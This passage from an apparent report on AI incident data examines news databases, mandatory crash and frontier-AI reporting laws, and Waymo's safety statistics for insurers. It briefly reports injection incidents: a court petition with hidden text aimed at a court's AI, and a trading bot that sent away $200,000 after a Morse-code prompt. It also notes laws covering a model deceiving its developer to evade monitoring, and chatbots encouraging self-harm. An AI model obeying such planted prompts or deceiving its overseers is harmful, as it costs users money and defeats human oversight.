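Slow reporting, by contrast, makes counts for recent months too low. Abraham and colleagues found that driverless car incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) since 2021, the mean delay was 17 days and the median was one day. To correct for delay, an analyst can divide a recent month's count by the share of reports that would normally have arrived by then. If a fifth usually arrive within the first month, the analyst multiplies that month's count by five, which is the largest correction Abraham and colleagues allow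 for deepfakes. This method works only if delays keep following their old pattern, and a search like the one in Kosovo disrupts that pattern.

The OECD's count has grown faster still, from 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. However, the monitor used older machine-learning techniques before November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying the earlier events to make the series consistent. Until it finishes, some of the rise may come from the change of classifier.

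More news about AI also means more news about AI going wrong. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as their number has grown. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's paper on the monitor's data, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. Shares remove the effect of growing interest in AI, but they don't measure risk, because more articles about AI investment would lower the share of incidents without making any system safer.

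### Which harms reach the news

The databases record some harms far more often than others, partly because some are more newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfakes may really be that common, but they also circulate in public and often show famous people. By contrast, someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved.

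Many entries also don't identify the AI developer. Booth found this gap in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. When a fake advert appears on Facebook, for example, journalists can name the platform but usually not the tool that produced the advert. An insurer that covers AI developers couldn't assign such a loss to any of its customers.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they often know about failures that journalists don't. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much companies disclose in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US-listed companies must describe their material risks in these filings, and a misstatement can make them liable. Of the 9,001 merged incidents, 1,901 involved a listed company with filings both before and after the event. The researchers sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked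 whether each company had disclosed the type that its incident fell under.

For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose risks that might cost their investors money, as the law requires.

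The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a filing that warns of "errors" in AI products does not add an incident to a count, even when the warning is accurate. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. And because its incidents come from the same three databases, it cannot show how many failures neither journalists nor companies made public.

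### A test against California's crash reports

Measuring how well a news-based database tracks real events requires a second, more complete record of the same events. Such a record exists for driverless cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's record month by month with the driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database over 85 months.

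The database had at most 4 entries a month, against as many as 22 reports, but its lower counts matter less than how weakly the two series moved together. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 means that they moved in perfect proportion and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in either series. Slow reporting doesn't explain the poor match. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the series against each other by up to six months, the correlation peaked at 0.199, with the database two months behind, and was still not statistically significant.

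The correlation could never have been near 1, though, because the database has so few entries. Suppose the state records an average of 9 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists pick one in 15 of them at random. The expected correlation between the two counts is about 0.4. The actual correlation is lower, so the database tracked the state's monthly count less closely than a small random sample would have.

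The counts differ partly because the database and the regulator's records don't cover the same events. The database includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Teslas that had a human driver supervising, and a complaint that Tesla had misrepresented what its software could do. The comparison therefore shows that the database's count can't substitute for the regulator's, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from the press's choice of stories.

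Abraham and colleagues then asked whether the database could at least reveal the general state of a risk. They borrowed the idea from public health, where agencies faced with unreliable case counts declare what phase an epidemic has reached. Their scheme has six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

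Fixed rules assigned each month to a phase according to how high the count was by the series' own standards and whether it was rising. The rules gave both records the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Given how often each record fell into each phase, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, or about 8 months. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

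κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from 46 months that the rules classed as "no evidenced occurrence" because the database had no entries for them. California received at least one collision report in each of those months.

The most serious mismatch came in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the state's record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, driverless-car incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was too small to rule out chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in press coverage. A regulator relying on the database would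 have seen no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

### Phases declared by experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the industry can identify the phase of a risk from news-based counts, although formulas can't. They illustrated this with the same driverless-car entries, setting aside the Teslas, assuming that incidents depended mainly on miles driven, and reading the reports for signs of new deployments. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, which fit some of the main changes in California's record. The method is plausible but has not yet been tested, because they convened no independent panel and had already analysed the state's data.

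Their second case is deepfakes, for which no regulator keeps a count and nobody knows how many people make them. The database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark a project with a star, much like a bookmark. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and let each star lose half its value every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. They measured media attention by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". The expected number of incidents in a month then followed from

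log(expected incidents) = time trend + b × media attention + log(star index),

where b is the estimated effect of attention. The last term builds in an assumption that twice as many stars mean twice as many incidents, all else being equal. Abraham and colleagues looked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and expected incidents, and found that it moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023. They concluded that deepfakes had gone from dormant to endemic.

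The shift remained after changes to the half-life of the stars and to several other settings. None of these checks addressed the main weakness, which is that stars measure programmers' interest in free software. They don't show whether a fraud gang uses a commercial product, or uses one free tool ten thousand times.

The risk estimate depends heavily on the number of stars, as the end of the series shows. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before. But in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its historical average, because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the risk per use fell or the index grew faster than use.

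Even naming the phase required judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had permanently reduced deepfake risk. A regulator would respond quite differently to the two labels.

They propose that experts make such judgments openly, with the statistics as one input. As a reason for care, they note that in early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog stated that deepfake fraud had become a default business model, and four days later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. A declared phase could help a regulator decide where to investigate first, but it wouldn't help an insurer set a price, because "endemic" could describe one fraud per thousand customers or one per million.

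### What an incomplete count can support

A news-based database is most useful for questions that don't involve a rate. It shows what kinds of harm occur, including some that few underwriters would have thought to name in a policy. Entries from mid-2026 include a court petition with hidden text meant to manipulate the court's AI, and a trading bot that sent away $200,000 in tokens after a user prompted it in Morse code. The database also gives a latest possible date for the first occurrence of a harm. If the earliest confirmed case is from 2023, the harm began in 2023 or before, and further searching can only make that date earlier.

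The average loss across the entries will probably be too high, even if each news story gives the victim's loss to the dollar, because large losses are more likely to become stories.

Mengesha and colleagues defend a more ambitious use. They argue that even an incomplete count sets a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. Their own example suggests that this minimum may be far below the true number. For 2024 they found two entries in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, but they estimated that there were 2.4 million such responses in the United States. The minimum is also less reliable than it seems, because three of the twelve entries for 2025 described safety tests in which researchers had drawn harmful answers out of a chatbot and no user in distress was involved.

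Mengesha and colleagues therefore use the databases mainly as a check and build their estimates from other sources. An analyst who follows their method starts with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, from direct measurements where they exist, from partial sources combined where they don't, and from experts' ranges as a last resort. The two trends then place the risk in one of four categories:

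| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The comparison holds only if the bias in the record is the same in both periods, but in the Cruise case, press attention rose just as collisions fell. The same may happen whenever a scandal leads a company to fix or withdraw its product. The bias is more likely to stay constant for harms that get little attention, but those harms also have the fewest entries.

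The method has one safeguard that a raw count lacks. If experts can't agree, or if the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, Mengesha and colleagues tell the analyst to give no estimate and to report that as the finding.

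## What mandatory reporting adds

Mandatory reporting can produce a much more complete count of incidents than a news-based database, because the legal duty to report falls on the company that built or runs the system. Whether that count can be turned into a rate depends on who has to report, which events trigger a report, and whether anyone also reports exposure. The rules for automated vehicles cover these points well enough to support a frequency estimate, but the newer laws for the most advanced AI models do not.

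### Crash reports to the federal regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 for two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A driver-assistance system of the kind engineers call Level 2 steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They bind only the manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and they cover crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the outcome and on the type of system:

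| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Otherwise, a vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Otherwise, damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
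| Lesser damage, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, puts the number of named companies at 106. It forecasts about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. These figures estimate paperwork rather than count crashes, but they indicate the size of the record. If the 5,425 reports were spread evenly over the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report on automated driving, each company would file about 81 a year, and its yearly count would have a relative error of about 11%. In practice, the companies that drive most will file far more reports than this and the others far fewer.

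NHTSA clearly defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A vehicle can be involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed. A company's duty to report begins when it hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't verified the facts, so some reports will be wrong. Commenters asked for independent verification, but NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports. Instead, the agency compares the companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

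The count is probably close to complete for automated driving, because these vehicles carry many sensors and tend to send detailed data to the company. It is much less complete for driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, most of these cars belong to private owners, and some can't transmit crash data. Their manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. A manufacturer with better data links may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often. A ranking of manufacturers by these counts would partly reflect their data links, so the driver-assistance record fails the second of the five conditions.

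The 2025 amendment also makes it harder to compare years. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the previous version required a report of every automated-driving crash, however small the damage, and of driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. It also led several companies to report the same crash. A drop in reports after June 2025 could be due entirely to these changes. An analyst can correct for some of them by applying the new criteria to the old reports and by using the identifier that NHTSA assigns to reports of the same crash, although the identifier can be missing or wrong if a company misreports the vehicle's details.

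In a smaller change, companies with no crashes no longer confirm each month that they have nothing to report. This saves work, but outside analysts can't tell a company with no crashes from one that forgot to report, so they can't apply the rule of three.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, so anyone can count them. But companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal data alone lack the exposure figures needed to calculate a crash rate. During the 2026 consultation, some commenters asked for mileage, and NHTSA declined. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This is a reasonable position for an agency that looks for defects, since a single crash report can be enough to open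 an investigation.

Companies may also ask the agency to withhold three items: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. If the version is withheld, an actuary can't use the public file to estimate a separate rate for each software version.

The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and it applied to renew that approval in May 2026.

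### Miles from California

Companies that test automated vehicles in California already report their mileage once a year, which provides the missing denominator for that state's roads. California DMV (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, put the total at more than 9 million miles for the year to November 2025. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced wider duties in April 2026, some effective immediately and others phased in over the following months.

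The new rules for vehicles in commercial service, set out in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, work in three steps:

1. When a crash in California meets the federal criteria, the company sends the state the full federal report by the federal deadline. If NHTSA ever withdraws its order, the June 2025 criteria continue to apply in California.
2. Every quarter, the company reports how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads. For privately owned vehicles it can give a total without identifying each one.
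3. A company with no crashes, or no miles, has to say so.

The third step restores what the federal order dropped, and the first two cover the same vehicles on the same roads. If a company reports 12 crashes and 3 million miles in a quarter, its rate is 4 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 7.0. One quarter of data is not enough to distinguish it from a competitor at 6 per million, but a few years might be, if the software stayed the same. The crashes and miles match closely but not exactly. A crash counts if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds, even if a human had since taken over, while the mileage covers only autonomous driving, which raises the rate slightly.

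Because California has adopted the federal criteria for these vehicles, it also uses the federal threshold. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 of the state's collision reports from October 2014 to March 2026. Of these, 266 (27.4%) described rear-end collisions involving a stopped automated vehicle. NHTSA designed its 2025 threshold to filter out many crashes of this kind, where another vehicle hits a stationary one and does little damage. An analyst comparing the older reports with those filed under the new rules would first have to remove the minor crashes from the older set, or the crash rate would appear to fall.

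With that adjustment, crash reports and mileage data can together meet the first three conditions for automated vehicles in California. Researchers have used such crash reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

### Laws for the most advanced models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them (more than 10²⁶ operations). They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

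- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
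- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last item doesn't require any loss, so reports under the law can include some near misses. But the developer must judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, and two developers could judge the same event differently, which is less likely with a criterion such as airbag deployment.

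New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, and its definitions are close to California's. Illinois adopted a 72-hour rule in July 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The EU has two reporting regimes, and both cover less severe incidents. Article 73 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must report any serious incident to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days, but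 it is 10 days for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure.

This duty was scheduled to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. By December 2026, there would be four months of reports under the original timetable, but none if the rules were postponed to those dates.

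The second regime covers general-purpose models classified under the Act as posing systemic risk. Their providers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Act requires only that they report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

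The regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Least severe event that triggers a report | Usage reported? | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, automated driving | Minor property damage | No | Individual reports, monthly | In force |
| California DMV, commercial service | Same as NHTSA | Yes, miles per quarter | Reports and mileage from the existing testing programme | Adopted, phasing in |
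| EU, high-risk systems | One serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | No | No required count | Due August 2026, delay proposed |
| EU, general-purpose models | One serious harm or a serious security breach | No | No required count | In force |
| SB 53 | One injury after a loss of control, or dangerous deception | No | Annual anonymised summary, from January 2027 | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No | Annual report | Begins January 2027 |

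By December 2026, none of the four AI laws in the table had required anyone to publish a count of incidents. California's first summary will combine incidents from different developers and remove their names, so it may give a total but no rate for any one model. None of the laws requires developers to report how many people use a model or how many conversations they have with it.

Harm is also harder to attribute to other AI systems than to automated vehicles, whose logs can show whether the system was driving. Under Article 73, a provider's duty to report begins once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, the provider has to judge why he did it. Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report the same death, because it hasn't lost control of the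 model and the harm falls far short of a catastrophe.

### What a high threshold removes

Most kinds of accident cause many small losses and few large ones. A reporting threshold keeps only the large ones, so it removes most of the events anyone could use to estimate a frequency.

Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 incidents a year, and their costs follow the Pareto distribution introduced earlier, with α = 1.5 and θ = $10,000. The average loss is then $20,000, and a law would record these numbers at each threshold:

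| Threshold for a report | Expected reports a year | Relative error of one year's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| $1,000 | 87,000 | 0.3% |
| $100,000 | 2,700 | 1.9% |
| $1 million | 99 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 0.003 | No usable estimate |

A $1,000 reporting threshold barely reduces accuracy. A threshold of $1 million still produces enough reports to follow the rate of large losses from year to year, but it misses 99.9% of incidents and 85% of the total cost. With a threshold of $1 billion, the regulator would wait about 300 years for its first report. If AI became three times as dangerous, the wait would still be about 100 years, too long for the reports to reveal the change.

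An empty record provides only a little information. By the rule of three, ten years without a report rule out only rates above 0.3 catastrophes a year, or roughly one every three years.

An analyst also cannot safely infer the number of small losses from the number of large ones. If α were 2 instead of 1.5, the same 99 reports above $1 million would imply about a million incidents a year, ten times as many. Choosing between these values of α requires knowing the shape of the whole distribution, most of which lies below the reporting threshold.

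There are still good reasons for high thresholds. Companies are more likely to notice a death than a small error, so a record of severe events is usually more complete. Reporting also takes time. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours, so reporting 100,000 small incidents would take 200,000 hours. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency also found that minor collisions were less likely to help it find defects, so it raised its own threshold. Even so, 2,615 of the 5,425 automated-driving reports it expects each year, or 48%, concern crashes too minor for the five-day deadline. Under the driver-assistance criteria, none of these crashes would have to be reported, and neither would some of the tow-aways.

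The purposes conflict less than they seem to, because estimating a frequency doesn't require a full report on every event. A regulator could ask for details of severe incidents, but only a monthly total for minor ones and a figure for usage. The total would need a definition that all companies apply in the same way, which is harder for a chatbot's mistakes than for minor damage to cars.

### Confidential reports on the aviation model

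CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Its main aim is to give insurers the loss data they lack. The database would have two tracks:

- **Voluntary.** Companies would send in routine incidents, and NIST would remove identifying details. In return they would get confidentiality and some legal protection. CSIS thinks NIST could set this up without new legislation.
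- **Mandatory.** Companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where disclosure carries the greatest legal risk. This would probably need an act of Congress, which could set a threshold and a deadline and protect the reports from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

The voluntary track copies the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mistake get limited protection from enforcement, and NASA removes their names from the report. According to CSIS, the system receives tens of thousands of reports a year about near misses that would otherwise stay hidden from regulators.

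The argument for confidentiality is that the people who know most about a failure also have the most to lose by describing it. A company whose AI approved fraudulent invoices has no reason to tell the public, so the incident will probably never appear in a database built from news reports. A confidential report can explain how the error happened and who caught it, even when it caused no loss. CSIS adds that AI incidents are safer to share than cybersecurity flaws, because attackers can't use a report of an invented medical code. That is true of simple errors, but thieves could copy the method described in a report on the trading bot that was tricked by a prompt in Morse code.

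CSIS describes a remarkable consensus behind the idea. An industry report from July 2026, with 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations, recommends a similar voluntary database at NIST. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are sceptical that insurers can regulate AI, also want standardised incident data, but they concluded from the history of cyber insurance that regulators should make the collection mandatory. The consensus therefore doesn't extend to whether companies should have a choice about reporting.

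Voluntary reports alone can't provide the base rates that CSIS expects actuaries to begin estimating once enough incidents accumulate by sector and type of use. However many reports arrive, nobody knows what share of incidents companies report or how much activity produced those incidents. The share is also likely to change. Companies are most likely to report in exchange for legal protection when they fear enforcement, so a new law or a well-publicised lawsuit could double the number of reports even if the number of failures stayed the same. NASA warns users of the aviation database not to infer from the reports how common a problem is. Aviation's accident rates come from mandatory accident reports and records of hours flown.

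Usage data are harder to obtain than incident data. CSIS cites a Lloyd's Market Association survey which found that insurers "are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little usage data when they write a policy. The proposed database would collect incidents, but CSIS doesn't list usage among the things companies would report. Adding it would be simple in principle. Each participating company could report its number of conversations or automated decisions every quarter, and confirm when it had no incidents. If those companies reported every incident, we could calculate a real rate, but only for companies willing to take part, which may be more careful than the rest.

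Anonymity makes it difficult to calculate incident rates, because an analyst needs to know which company's usage to divide by. It also makes shared failures difficult to detect, because the analyst needs to know which model and version were involved. If NIST kept those details and removed only the company's name, the model and the level of usage might still identify the company when a few providers supply most models. NIST could instead keep the full records private and publish only rates for groups of companies. This would protect the people who report, but insurers couldn't check the figures or price one model differently from another.

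## Autonomous vehicle crashes

Driverless cars have the best incident data of any kind of AI system. US regulators define what counts as a crash, companies have to report it, and the largest operator, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. With these data an analyst can show that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is much harder to estimate how often they are in fatal crashes, or what it should cost to insure them in a new city.

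### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their record proved anything about safety. They were writing for RAND, a US research institute, and took as their target the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the result, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. This is the rule of three applied to driving:

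3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Proving that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes even longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. If the fleet has m deaths, human drivers would have had 1.25m over the same distance. For a one-sided 95% test, the gap of 0.25m has to reach 1.645√m, which happens at about 43 deaths. At the fleet's lower rate, 43 deaths take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the same figure from RAND but objects that such models rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

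A difference in risk shows up sooner when it is larger or when the outcome is more common. Testimony from RAND puts the American rates for 2015 at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, or about 70 injuries for every death.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the total of just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for three months earlier. The June total is almost exactly RAND's distance, but RAND's figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. Injuries provide stronger evidence, but to use it, analysts need to know how often human drivers would have had the same crashes.

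### Matching crashes to a human benchmark

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and data on crashes by human drivers from state police records. The two sources differ in what they include, so comparing them directly would favor either Waymo or human drivers.

Robotaxi companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. Waymo therefore compares its crashes with those of human drivers only on outcomes that both company reports and police records capture fairly well: any injury, airbag deployment, and serious injury or death. For serious injuries, it requests the police report on each of its own crashes and applies the same police severity codes to both groups.

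The comparison also depends on whether an analyst counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles together, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits a human-driven car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles in crashes for both its own cars and human drivers.

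NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If human drivers fail to report some of those as well, those comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

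The last adjustment is for the mix of streets. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles looks slightly worse. But human drivers with the company's mix of streets would have had 4.8, so its crash rate is 38% lower than theirs. Waymo reweights the human rate this way, using small map cells. It can't do the same for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

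### What 3 and 183 crashes can establish

After these adjustments, Waymo's published reductions imply the following counts for the 271.3 million miles. The credibility column uses the square-root rule with its standard of 1,082 events.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo's count | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.05 |
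| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 | 0.27 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 | 0.41 |

Three serious crashes are enough to show that the rate is lower than human drivers' rate. If the long-run average for this distance were 8.8 crashes, the top of the interval, it would still be 15% of the human figure. Even then, the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the difference to disappear.

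The same three crashes give only a rough estimate of the rate itself. The top of the interval is 14 times the bottom, so an insurer that priced coverage for serious injuries from this record alone could charge several times too much or too little. Waymo would have to drive about 98 billion miles to reach 1,082 serious crashes at the observed rate.

The estimate for injuries of any kind is much more precise, at 0.67 per million miles with an interval from 0.58 to 0.78. Full credibility would take 1.6 billion miles, which is another six to seven years away at the pace of spring 2026, though the fleet is growing.

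A credibility of 0.41 leaves 59% of the weight for another source of data. If an insurer gave that weight to the human crash rate, the estimate would be 0.41 × 0.67 + 0.59 × 3.77, or 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, which is more than three times the top of the interval. The record is too short to meet the classical standard, but it is long enough to show that the human rate is the wrong one to average it with. The record of other driverless fleets would be a better choice, if they published one.

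Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Human drivers would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars were in 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers are 169 and 88. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most front-to-rear crashes involving a robotaxi, another driver runs into it, which limits how many of them better software can prevent.

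All these totals pool several generations of software, a practice Waymo defends as routine in research on safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging the technology so far, but an insurer needs a rate for the next version. Waymo drove about a third of the miles in the first half of 2026, which helps a little because those miles are recent.

### Checks from outside the company

The analysis that shows Waymo's vehicles are safe is Waymo's own. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and made the underlying data available to download, but a comparison by someone else is the most useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such comparison, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

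The three researchers removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi count rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count. They read the written account of each robotaxi crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases together. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 Waymo crashes that were certainly or possibly worth reporting. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (interval 60% to 75%).

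The judgement of which crashes were too minor to report is subjective and relies on the companies' accounts, so the count may be too low. Federal data noted police involvement in 16% of all the crashes judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

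For injuries, the two methods agree on the comparison but not on the rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, all areas | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| IIHS study, all areas | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Waymo's analysis, San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| IIHS study, San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |

Waymo's analysis defines injury crashes more broadly, corrects for under-reporting and covers a later period, so both of its overall rates are about two and a half times those in the IIHS study. These differences largely cancel out in the ratio, but an insurance premium depends on the rate itself, so using 0.67 instead of 0.28 would more than double it.

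Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the streets where its cars drive, and the human injury rate in Waymo's benchmark is five times as high. The IIHS study found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all severities than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. The human crash data support this, since the two areas have nearly the same rate of injury crashes, but Phoenix police record about three times as many crashes without injury per mile. Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California.

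Critics also object to using the average driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls that standard far too low. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair. A regulator deciding how safe a robotaxi ought to be may well want a stricter standard. An insurer needs the robotaxi's own rate and, once that rate is credible, doesn't need a human standard.

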